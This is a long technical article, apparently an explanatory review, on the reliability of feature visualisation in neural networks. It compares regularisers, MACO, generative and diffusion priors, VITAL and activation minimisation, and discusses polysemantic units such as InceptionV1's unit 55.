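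Both studies concern attacks on a network's output, so they are only indirectly relevant to images optimised for a hidden unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski made a more direct comparison by optimising images for individual channels of one layer in Stable Diffusion and for features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the same layer. The features gave much clearer images, such as human figures and diagonal strokes, while the channels often gave mixed animal parts or noise. This is consistent with overlapping features causing much of the problem, but the researchers judged the images by eye and tuned the regularisers separately for the two groups.

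One suggested explanation is that optimising for channels found adversarial peaks, because two channels reached activations of 14.3 and 11.7, far above their usual ranges of 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5. But the feature for diagonal strokes also reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and its image was clear. An unusually high activation is therefore not a reliable sign of noise. The features also collapsed into noise when the optimisation began without a starting picture, so either the autoencoder had not fully separated them or superposition is only part of the cause.

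## What do regularisers and learned priors fix, and what do they bring in?

A regulariser steers the optimisation away from unnatural images. It can be a penalty, a random change to the image at each step, or a model of what photographs look like. *Feature Visualization* arranges regularisers from weak to strong. Optimisation with no constraint produces adversarial noise, while the strongest possible constraint allows only real photographs, so the search returns dataset examples, including any features that merely correlate with what makes the neuron fire. Frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors fall between these extremes, in order of increasing strength. According to the article, weak regularisers avoid misleading correlations but produce images less connected to real inputs, while strong ones produce realistic images that may bring the correlations back.

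Every regulariser expresses an assumption about which images are likely. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues show this by writing many versions of the method as a single update rule:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε₁ ∂log p(y | x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + noise

Here p(y | x) is the softmax probability of the target unit y, and p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images. The ε₁ term raises the unit's activation relative to the others, the ε₂ term makes the image more natural, and the noise adds variety. Setting ε₂ to zero treats all images as equally likely, which leads to adversarial noise. Shrinking every pixel value slightly at each step amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around their average. Blurring, random transformations and generative models act as more complex versions of p(x).

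### Frequency penalties

The most direct way to reduce fine noise is to penalise it. Total variation, a common penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. It is equivalent to penalising the squared amplitude of each frequency in the image, with heavier penalties for higher frequencies. Both methods also weaken edges, because sharp edges contain high frequencies too. A bilateral filter preserves edges somewhat better because it averages only neighbouring pixels of similar value.

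In the linear example, the 10,000 fine patterns (h) made up 86% of the energy in the best image when all inputs counted equally, and the stripes (s) made up the rest. Suppose instead that a penalty counts fine patterns ten times as heavily as stripes, so the program maximises

a − ½(s² + b² + 10 Σ h_i²)

The best value for each input is its weight divided by its penalty factor, which gives s = 2 for the stripes and h = 0.005 for each fine pattern. The stripes then have an energy of 4 and the fine patterns together 0.25, so the fine patterns' share of the energy falls from 86% to about 6%. A person would see a clean picture of stripes, but the fine patterns, though too faint to notice, still supply 2.5 of the total activation of 6.5, or 38%.

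The same penalty gives a misleading picture of a unit that does detect fine texture. Suppose a unit computes a = 0.5s + 2t, where t is a fine texture common in photographs, such as the weave of cloth. With equal penalties, the texture makes up 94% of the best image's energy. With the tenfold penalty, it makes up 14%, and the image shows mainly stripes, although the unit gives texture four times the weight of stripes. The penalty treats a texture that drives the unit in photographs the same way as noise that appears only during optimisation. A smooth optimised image is therefore weak evidence that a unit does not respond to fine detail.

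### Random transformations and the Fourier representation

Random transformations suppress patterns that need every pixel in exactly the right place, such as light and dark columns one pixel wide, but barely affect a stripe 20 pixels wide. They are more selective than a frequency penalty, because a unit that responds to woven cloth wherever the threads fall can still produce an image of woven cloth. However, they also weaken patterns that a unit responds to only at an exact position, size or angle. Patterns that survive small shifts and rotations remain in the image, whether or not they occur in photographs.

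The Fourier representation in the 2017 recipe is gentler still, because it only slows the growth of fine detail. For the linear unit with an equal penalty on all inputs, there is only one best image, and a long enough search would reach it from any representation. Fine patterns would again have 86% of that image's energy, so a cleaner picture would only mean that the search had stopped early.

These techniques worked well on InceptionV1 but less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the 2017 method to make 10 images for each ImageNet category from a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they report that extra transformations did not solve the problem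 in newer ones.

### MACO

Fel and colleagues responded with a fixed limit on every frequency. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Their method, magnitude-constrained optimisation or MACO, sets every magnitude to its average across ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. If F is the conversion from pixels to waves, the image is

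x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the adjustable phases. At every step, the image has the same balance of broad and fine detail as an average photograph. The researchers chose this constraint because people recognise objects mainly by phase. They added random noise and random crops that covered about a quarter of the image on average, and ran 256 steps.

The linear example suggests a limit to this approach. Fixing the magnitudes is like fixing the size of each input at its typical value in photographs and choosing only its sign. The stripes are then 1 or −1, and each fine pattern is 0.01 or −0.01. The activation is highest when all of them are positive, with the stripes adding 2 and the fine patterns adding 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. No single pattern is unnaturally strong, but in photographs the patterns are never all positive at once. The ball must also appear at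 full strength, as 1 or −1, even though it has no effect on the activation. The comparison is only approximate, because phase can take more values than a sign can, but it explains why MACO might still need random transformations and why its images might contain material that the unit ignores.

Fel and colleagues' own measurements fit the first of these predictions. They removed parts of the method one at a time for a transformer called FlexiViT and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a network's activations for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. MACO's FID was 208 with crops and noise, 299 without crops, and 325 with neither. The 2017 method's FID was 259 with its own transformations and 313 without them. Fixing the magnitudes therefore did not improve the FID when there were no transformations, although it slightly improved another measure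 of naturalness. Much of the benefit came from the crops, either alone or combined with the fixed magnitudes.

The researchers use a transparency mask to hide irrelevant parts of the image. They average the gradient at each pixel over the whole optimisation run and fade out regions where the average is small. This requires no extra computation, but the mask can't separate properties within a region, so if a relevant texture and an irrelevant colour overlap, both stay visible.

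Images that looked more natural activated the unit less. The category score was 5.1 with the complete method and 11.7 when the program optimised the phases without crops or noise. Fel and colleagues consider this trade-off inherent and acknowledge that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network. If a unit relies on something that departs from the usual balance of frequencies, MACO cannot show it.

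The main evidence that MACO's images contain more than the peculiarities of a single network comes from tests on six other classifiers. For images from ResNetV2, these classifiers recognised the intended category in 82 to 97% of cases, compared with 20 to 64% for the 2017 method. For images from a vision transformer, the ranges were 48 to 84% for MACO and 25 to 62% for the 2017 method. Noise that exploits one network's quirks would probably not transfer so well. But classifiers trained on the same photographs learn many of the same correlates, as the hummingbird feeder experiments showed, so they may all recognise an image that shows a correlate rather than the object itself.

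The researchers also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate an output unit more. People who saw MACO images did better than people who saw no images, but the 2017 images made no significant difference.

An independent use of MACO gave mixed results. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) identified the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's answer for a photograph. They used MACO to construct one image that activated all six, and checked whether the classifier put this image in the same category as the photograph. It did so in 92% of cases for ResNet-50, but in only 11% for a vision transformer. Replacing the transformer's neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder raised the figure to 99%. The prior was the same both times, so the failure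 apparently came from the choice of units. For ResNet-50, using autoencoder features lowered the figure to 83%.

MACO's emphasis on phase seems reasonable for modern networks. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) reports that more accurate vision models rely more on phase, and that transformers generally rely on it more than convolutional networks. This makes it less likely that fixing the magnitude hides something important, though it still could for a particular unit.

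### Correlates return with a learned prior

MACO uses photographs only to measure the average strength of each wave. A stronger prior brings correlates back because it also captures which things occur together. In the two-input example, the unit's weights are w = (2, 0), but a penalty based on the covariance Σ of the photographs moves the best image to Σw = (2, 1.8), a striped ball. Weakening the penalty does not remove the ball, because the best image under a penalty of weight λ is Σw/λ. A smaller λ makes both values larger but leaves the ball 90% as strong as the stripes.

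A more serious problem appears in a comparison with a unit that has learned to use the ball, with a = 2s + 0.5b.

| Unit | Ball relative to stripes, penalty on size only | Ball relative to stripes, prior with covariance Σ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the ball | 0 | 0.90 |
| Uses the ball | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The two pictures differ clearly with the simple penalty, but with the learned prior both show a striped ball, and a viewer couldn't tell which unit uses it. Removing the ball from each finished picture would show that only the second unit does, because the first unit's activation would stay at 4 while the second's would fall from about 6.1 to 4.9.

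### Image generators

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator network as the prior. The generator turns a code, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. Its training had two main aims. It had to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, and it had to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs. To study a unit, the researchers kept the generator G and the classifier fixed and searched for the code y that maximises

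a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

They set λ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. This limits the program to images the generator can produce. The results were far more realistic than earlier ones, with natural colours and whole objects.

The choice of generator affected the layout of the picture. Generators trained to reconstruct images from convolutional layers produced many repeated fragments, while one trained on a later, fully connected layer produced coherent objects. The researchers suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small region, so the optimisation must arrange the regions without information about the whole. If one generator yields fragments and another a complete object for the same network, the arrangement alone cannot show whether the network has learned the object's overall shape. This may also apply to the scattered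 pieces of bell pepper in earlier images.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator was forcing the visualisations to look like natural images. They trained classifiers on photographs that had their colour channels swapped, were blurred or were cut into pieces, and then visualised the units with the same generator. If the prior had dominated, the pictures should have looked like ordinary photographs. Instead, the generator could also produce blurred, cut-up and wrongly coloured images. The colour test is the clearest, since the pictures reproduced the swapped colours in the training photographs.

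These controls show that the prior does not override what a network has learned about an image as a whole, but not whether the prior adds plausible details of its own. The 2016 paper argues that grass in the picture for "lawn mower" makes it more likely that the unit has learned to respond to grass. That inference would be sound if the optimisation used no information about photographs, but a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns might draw grass whether or not the unit responds to it.

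The 2019 survey describes a case in which researchers did check their synthesised images against a real photograph. Nguyen and colleagues used the generator to find images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images contained branches but no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed that a branch can be enough to produce such a caption. The prior cannot easily explain the missing birds in the synthesised images, because a generator trained on photographs would be more likely to add a bird to a branch than to leave it out.

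Generators can also mislead researchers who compare networks. The generator produced its best images for CaffeNet, the network it had learned to reconstruct images from, worse ones for GoogLeNet, and the worst for a 50-layer ResNet. Someone unaware of this could mistake a poor match between generator and network for a difference in what the networks had learned. The generator also drew human and animal faces badly, so a missing face was weak evidence that a unit did not respond to faces.

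### Text-guided diffusion

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion generate more realistic images than these early generators, usually from a text prompt. A method called DiffExplainer searches for a prompt whose images activate the target unit. The prompt consists of adjustable numbers in place of words, so people cannot read it. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, replaced these numbers with real words, in four steps:

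1. The program places a list of adjustable numbers in front of a sentence with blanks, and BERT fills in the blanks.
2. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence.
3. The classifier processes the image, and the program records the activation of the target unit.
4. The program calculates a gradient back through all three networks and uses it to change the adjustable numbers. The networks stay the same.

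The gradient that reached BERT was too weak to be useful by itself, so Carnemolla and colleagues also rewarded BERT for predicting the words that had worked best so far. They compared the resulting prompts with simpler ones for 30 ImageNet categories. In half of these, the classifier relied on spurious features, such as the background, and in the other half on core features of the object. The scores are roughly the number of images out of 100 that activated the intended category.

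| Source of the prompt | Spurious features | Core features |
|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 43 | 86 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41 | 79 |
| Captions of DiffExplainer images | 33 | 48 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |

For core features, DEXTER barely outperformed the category name alone. A convincing picture of the object may therefore show mainly what Stable Diffusion associates with the name. The improvement from 43 to 63 for spurious features is more informative, because the search found words that the name did not supply. For example, none of the classifier's five most important features for "dog sled" was a sled. The DiffExplainer row is not a fair test of that method's images, because its scores come from captions of the images instead of the original prompts.

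Carnemolla and colleagues ran two checks for content introduced by the language and image models. In one, they started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the category "tiger", and the method still recovered features of the right category. In the other, they took the most prominent visual cue from DEXTER's written report on a category and added it to the prompt, which raised the activation. They conclude that the cues are relevant to the classifier and not inventions of the language model. But Stable Diffusion also generated the images for the second check. Adding "snow" to a prompt might produce trees, dogs and harnesses as well as snow, and any of these could raise the activation.

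In a study with 100 people, DEXTER's images more often matched the meaning and context of the region the classifier attended to, whereas DiffExplainer's more often matched its shape, texture and colour. This difference illustrates a limitation of using words, which describe objects and settings better than a particular curve or weave. Zhou and colleagues call the problem an information bottleneck. Prompts can produce only some of the possible distributions of images, and the one that best represents a feature may not be among them. The bottleneck matters less for an output category, which already has a name, than for a hidden unit, which may respond to something that has no name.

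### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues avoid prompts by letting the feature's activation guide the diffusion model directly. They define the goal as a distribution of images, q, that satisfies two conditions. Its average activation must be at least m, and it must be as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p:

minimise KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))], subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

Here s(x) is the activation for image x, E_q is the average over q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Introducing a multiplier β for the condition on activation and setting the derivative to zero gives log q(x) = log p(x) + βs(x) − log Z. This is their sampling formula, with a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

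q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(β s(x))]

A higher target m requires a larger β. This is the smoother weighting that the researchers compared with a hard cut-off.

Their method, EnergyDPS, samples from q by starting with noise and using a diffusion model to remove it step by step. At each step, it estimates the finished image, calculates the feature's activation on that estimate, and shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The diffusion model supplies p and the feature supplies s.

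In the linear example, this formulation produces images that include a correlated feature the unit ignores. If p is a normal distribution with covariance Σ, then q is the same distribution with its centre moved to βΣw. With β = 1 the centre is (2, 1.8), so the typical sample is a striped ball. The average activation is 4 and the divergence from p is 2. A distribution centred at (2, 0), which shows stripes without a ball, has the same average activation, but its divergence is about 10.5. Images with the ball are therefore more likely under q, even though the ball has no effect on the unit. This is useful for showing what usually accompanies a high activation, but it makes the samples resemble dataset examples more than an isolated cause.

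Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on features of DINOv3 that they had extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. For 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, they adjusted the three methods to reach similar activations. Four people then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a common theme, without knowing which method had produced it. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. Two AI models gave similar rankings. Written descriptions of the EnergyDPS images also agreed with one another slightly more than descriptions of the other methods' images did.

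On one automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On another, EnergyDPS scored 6.78, DiffExplainer 6.75 and MACO 4.49. Realistic images score well on such measures, and a diffusion model produces them for almost any target, so a high score is little evidence that an image shows what the feature responds to. The ratings are more relevant, but a set of striped balls would have a clear common theme whether or not the feature responded to balls.

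In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second guide that rewarded agreement with a fixed text prompt, as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Across four images, the agreement score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against mixing an outside task into the explanation, but it also means that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally. Without the prompt, the diffusion model's prior determines much of the image content that the activation leaves undetermined.

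One way to identify what the prior contributes is to repeat the sampling with a different diffusion model. Details that change probably come from the prior. The rest are more likely to reflect what the neuron responds to, although they could also come from associations that both models learned from similar photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss evidence that the network uses but that looks unnatural. The method is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimisation.

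### VITAL

The method closest to dataset examples is VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues. It constructs an image whose activations in the network's layers are similar to those of a set of real reference images, usually 50, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For an output category, the reference images are random training photographs of that category. For a hidden unit, they are small patches from the photographs that activate it most.

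VITAL compares the optimised image's activations with those of reference images, ignoring where in the image each activation occurs. For each channel, it sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, does the same for every reference image, and averages the reference images' sorted lists. It then moves each activation in the optimised image towards the value at the same rank in the average list. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 0 and 4 at three positions because the image contains two copies of a motif. If the average list is 0, 1 and 6, the targets for the three positions are 6, 0 and 1. The optimisation strengthens one copy and weakens the other, which is how VITAL reduces repetition.

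Görgün and colleagues made images for the ImageNet categories and checked whether the network used to produce each image assigned it to the right category, and whether CLIP, which played no part in producing it, did so too. The results for ResNet50 are below, with DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses activation statistics, for comparison.

| Images | Accuracy of the same network | Accuracy of CLIP | FID |
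|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

VITAL directly imitates the activation statistics that the FID compares, so its good score is unsurprising. CLIP's accuracy is better evidence that the pictures are recognisable. The low scores for MACO contrast with the high transfer rates that Fel and colleagues reported for a different network and larger images. Such comparisons depend heavily on the settings, and in both cases the team that ran the comparison had developed the winning method.

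For 90 hidden neurons, VITAL's images activated the neuron slightly more on average than the 50 photographs that activate it most. MACO's images activated it less than those photographs, although MACO, unlike VITAL, is designed to maximise activation. VITAL's images therefore contain something that drives the neuron, but they may also contain much from the reference patches that does not.

In the first of two user studies, 58 people rated how well images matched a category name or a set of reference patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. Descriptions of its images had a median similarity to the correct category more than 0.2 higher than descriptions of the other methods' images, where 1 is a perfect match. In the second study, 42 people predicted the effect of covering parts of a photograph. For nine hidden neurons, they were right 95% of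 the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. For four output categories, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, and more than 90% with the other two methods.

The task with reference patches favours VITAL, whose images were built to match those patches. The free descriptions avoid this problem, but they test whether people can identify the category. Typical surroundings in a picture could help people do so even if those surroundings had no effect on the network. The prediction task comes closer to testing what affects the unit, but it showed smaller differences and covered only 13 units.

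An experiment with contaminated references shows more directly that the reference images contribute visible content to the picture. Adding 5, 10 and then 20 images from other categories to the reference set lowered CLIP's accuracy from 67% to 61%, 56% and 47%, and raised the FID from 59 to 113. The network's own accuracy stayed above 99.8% throughout, so the usual check, whether the network still recognises its own category, did not detect the change.

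To keep out irrelevant content, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target unit before matching. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards through the network and divides the unit's activation among the earlier activations that produced it. This excludes the ball in the linear example, because an input with zero weight has zero relevance. In a deep network, however, the picture can be no more accurate than the attribution method.

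The relevance weights can also make a picture harder to recognise. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image made without the weights showed the whole mushroom, while the one made with them mainly showed the cap and its colour. Görgün and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network relies only on those parts. They describe a trade-off between images that people understand easily and images that reflect what the network relies on. For output categories they chose images that are easier to understand, so their main results for categories come from images made without the weights.

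## How much does the strongest input reveal about a neuron's ordinary behaviour?

Even an optimised image without artifacts shows a unit at only one extreme. Photographs rarely push a unit that far, and later layers also use its weak and moderate activations. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the journal Distill, describes the full range of activations for unit 379 of layer mixed3b in InceptionV1. Before ReLU, the unit's value averages about −200 and is above zero in only 11% of cases. Above zero, the number of inputs falls exponentially as the activation rises.

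The researchers sampled photographs at random from each level of activation. The photographs with the highest activations contained curves much like those in the unit's optimised image. Weaker activations came from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or at the wrong angle, and many photographs with activations near zero showed straight lines. The optimised image is a good guide to this unit because a lower activation means a worse match to the image.

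Other units are less regular. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP, reports that a neuron sometimes responds to different kinds of input at medium and strong activation. An optimised image of such a neuron could accurately show what causes its rare strong activations but misrepresent what causes the more common medium ones. The DINOv3 unit that responded moderately to tennis courts and strongly to tennis balls may be an example.

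### Facets

Many units can be strongly activated by several different-looking kinds of input, which researchers call the unit's facets. A classifier's output unit for "dog", for instance, should respond both to a close-up of a dog's face and to a whole dog seen from the side. Each run of gradient ascent moves towards one local maximum, so the image it produces often shows only one facet.

A neuron's strongest input can be misleading, as with the dog-fur detector, unit 143 of layer mixed4a. Its first optimised image suggested that it detected the top of a dog's head. If that were right, it would not respond to fur on a dog's flank or to a furry-looking spoon. Olah and colleagues corrected this guess with their diversity term, which rewards differences between images optimised together.

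For each image, the program writes the table G, which records how strongly pairs of channels fire together, as one long list, vec(G). It then compares the lists for every pair of images a and b:

C = −Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Each fraction is a cosine similarity. It equals 1 if the two tables have the same proportions and 0 if they have no entries in common.

To see what counts as a difference, suppose a layer has only two channels, one that detects curves and one that detects eyes, and each has an activation of 3 wherever it fires. In the first image, both fire at the same position, so all four entries of G are 9.

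| Second image | Similarity to the first |
|---|---|
| Curves and eyes together, at another position | 1 |
| Curves and eyes at separate positions | 0.71 |
| Curves without eyes | 0.5 |

Moving the whole pattern elsewhere does not improve the score, because G sums over all positions. The program has to change which patterns occur or which occur together. For unit 97 of layer mixed4a, this produced four different curved patterns, whereas ordinary optimisation had produced only one.

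The number of images affects the result. Four images can show at most four distinct facets, and the diversity term pushes them apart even if the unit has only one facet. The images may also not differ in the ways a person would want. Olah and colleagues note that their images for the ball detector did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

Methods that begin with photographs can separate facets more naturally. One approach records a network's activations for the whole training set, groups similar ones into clusters and optimises an image for the centre of each cluster. Another, by Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues, starts the optimisation from a varied set of photographs, so that each run reaches a different local maximum. According to *Feature Visualization*, this second approach had limited success. Both depend on the dataset, so they may reveal less about how a unit responds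 to other kinds of input.

### The unit for cats, foxes and cars

The facets of the fur detector have something obvious in common, but for unit 55 of layer mixed4e, the diversity term produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues described this unit as a strange mixture of ideas and took it as a sign that neurons may not be the right parts of a network to study. It became a standard example of a polysemantic unit, and Anthropic (2023) cited it to explain why researchers should look for components other than neurons.

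*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explanation posted on the forum LessWrong, considers whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars might actually detect sleekness. If so, varied images optimised to activate it strongly should also include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. The post reports that researchers ran experiments of this kind and found only cats and cars, which was supposed to rule out a hidden connection.

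The usual explanation was superposition. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, had helped to establish the original interpretation, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He attributes most of the apparent confusion to weak interpretability tools and the architecture of InceptionV1, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

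*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that unit 55 detects V shapes. The narrow face of a fox, the front of a car, a burst of flame and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activate it. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces lower its activation. According to this account, the earlier images were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. The optimiser could easily raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, and people who saw them concluded that the unit detected animals.

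According to 高, Cammarata's team made two changes to the method. They tuned the regularisers to make the optimisation follow the same pattern of activations as real images, and they examined the inputs that lowered the unit's value most as well as those that raised it most. The second change makes the hypothesis easier to refute, because "V shapes and not round ones" has to explain two sets of pictures that have little else in common, rather than the single set that "V shapes" has to explain.

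The examples are still compatible with a weaker claim, because many photographs contain a V somewhere, such as in a roof, an open book or a folded collar, and someone looking for one will often find it. If most of these photographs leave the unit inactive, "V shape" has high recall and low precision, like "animal" as a description of the pet neuron. The unit might also respond to V shapes and, separately, to cat fur. Showing that plain V shapes activate the unit, and that rounding the outline of a cat's face reduces its response, would be much stronger evidence than more examples.

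If Cammarata is right, the diversity term had already produced the relevant evidence. The program had pushed the images of the cat, the fox and the car to differ, so whatever they still shared probably helped activate the unit. People named the objects and may have overlooked the outline. The main problem would then be how people read the images, although stray whiskers and fur made them easier to misread.

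A second example in the essay is a group of units in InceptionV1 that appeared to detect dogs but also received signals from a car detector. Cammarata and Chris Olah had presented this circuit as evidence of superposition, in which later layers supposedly separated the car signal from the dog signal. He now says that no later unit uses the combined signal. 高 reports that the team traced gradients, disabled connections and concluded that the units detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The optimised images showed dogs because the training data contained far more dogs than cars.

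These findings do not rule out superposition in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that sparse autoencoders could split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to interpret. But those features may still be related, since an autoencoder might also split a V detector into features for V-shaped faces and V-shaped cars.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as recursive generalisation, in which a unit gradually extends its response to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the sound "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain the sound. Each extension makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might call the neuron polysemantic.

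*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes several objections to his wider claims. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much. These objections concern neural networks in general, and none includes another explanation of unit 55.

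For language models, the answer depends partly on how much of a neuron's activation range researchers examine. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's range. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These shares change with the cut-off for weak activations. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and technologies such as steam engines, which a list of its strongest inputs would leave out.

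In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that language-model neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) agree that neurons fire for unrelated inputs but examine what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. What a neuron's inputs have in common may therefore be apparent only from its effect on later layers, which a strongly activating input cannot show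 by itself.

### Units that respond to absences

A high activation can also depend on the absence of a feature, such as the snout of another breed of dog. The strongest inputs don't contain that feature, so Hesse and colleagues also search for the input that minimises the activation. The search has to use the value before ReLU, because ReLU outputs zero for every input that fails to activate the unit.

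Hesse and colleagues first tested this on a small network they built by hand, so they knew exactly what each unit computed. They modelled it on fruit fly neurons that respond to movement in one direction unless something also moves in the opposite direction. The network compares two consecutive video frames, and its first layer detects left-to-right and right-to-left motion separately. One output subtracts the right-to-left signal from the left-to-right signal, with weights of 1 and −1, while another averages the two.

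For the output that subtracts, the strongest input showed only left-to-right motion. Someone who saw only this input would wrongly predict a response to scenes with motion in both directions. The weakest input showed right-to-left motion, which suppresses the output. For the output that averages, the lowest activation was zero, so the test correctly found nothing that suppressed it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" learned positive weights for red and blue and a negative weight for green. Its strongest inputs showed the other colours, and only its weakest input showed green. Unexpectedly, the output for "green pixel" also learned to respond to the absence of red, although red did not help distinguish the two classes. Training had given the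 two outputs roughly opposite weights.

The patch experiment with VGG19 showed that this suppression also occurs in networks trained on photographs. Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other networks and again measured the average activation.

| Patch added | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 0.25 | −0.17 |
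| Least activating | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In ResNet-50, the least activating patches removed more than 80% of the average activation, while random patches removed about 10%. The effect was less distinct in the vision transformer, where a random patch lowered the average by 0.04 and the least activating patch lowered it by 0.10. Even patches that activated the unit elsewhere lowered the average slightly.

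The same experiment tested a method that uses correlation to find concepts whose absence is associated with a unit's firing. It describes each unit with a logical expression such as "water and not blue", choosing the one that best matches where the unit fires in a labelled dataset. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concept after "not", the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units. These concepts did not overlap with the units' activity in the dataset, but they did not suppress it either, so a concept that never accompanies a unit's firing need not be what prevents it.

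In ResNet-50, the suppressing patches often came from categories similar to the one the unit supported. A unit important for "Border Collie", for instance, responded negatively to parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed. The paper gives only three examples, but the pattern makes sense for a classifier that has to distinguish many similar breeds.

A missing object can also mislead a network in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions after adding a colourful patch to every benign one. They then used an existing technique to train it not to treat the patch as evidence for "benign". The classifier still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising this second association as well raised the figure to 43%. No malignant lesion in the training data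 had a patch, so the strongest examples for "malignant" would not reveal the problem.

Minimisation also has limits. Hesse and colleagues took their weakest inputs from datasets, and a minimum constructed by gradient descent would probably contain the same kinds of noise as a maximum. A low value is also not always meaningful. ReLU turns both −1 and −200 into zero before the next layer receives them, so training puts little direct pressure on how inputs are arranged below zero. However, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that negative values before ReLU are often interpretable. Pasting a suspected suppressor into an image that activates the unit, as in the patch experiment, tests whether it lowers positive activations.

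### Two extremes and everything between them

The minimum and the maximum together still leave most of a unit's behaviour open. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved how little they guarantee. For a unit with activation f, they assume that a researcher has found the true extremes:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

The four facts are the images that produce the unit's lowest and highest activations, followed by those two activations. A decoder D is any rule that uses these facts to predict the unit's activation for every other image. A person who looks at the two images and guesses how the unit will respond to a photograph also counts as a decoder.

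A decoder can predict the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every input without using the images. Its error is never more than half the distance between f_min and f_max, because no activation lies outside that range.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error for an arbitrary neural network. For every decoder and every unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same four facts for which the decoder's largest error is at least

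(f′_max − f′_min)/2

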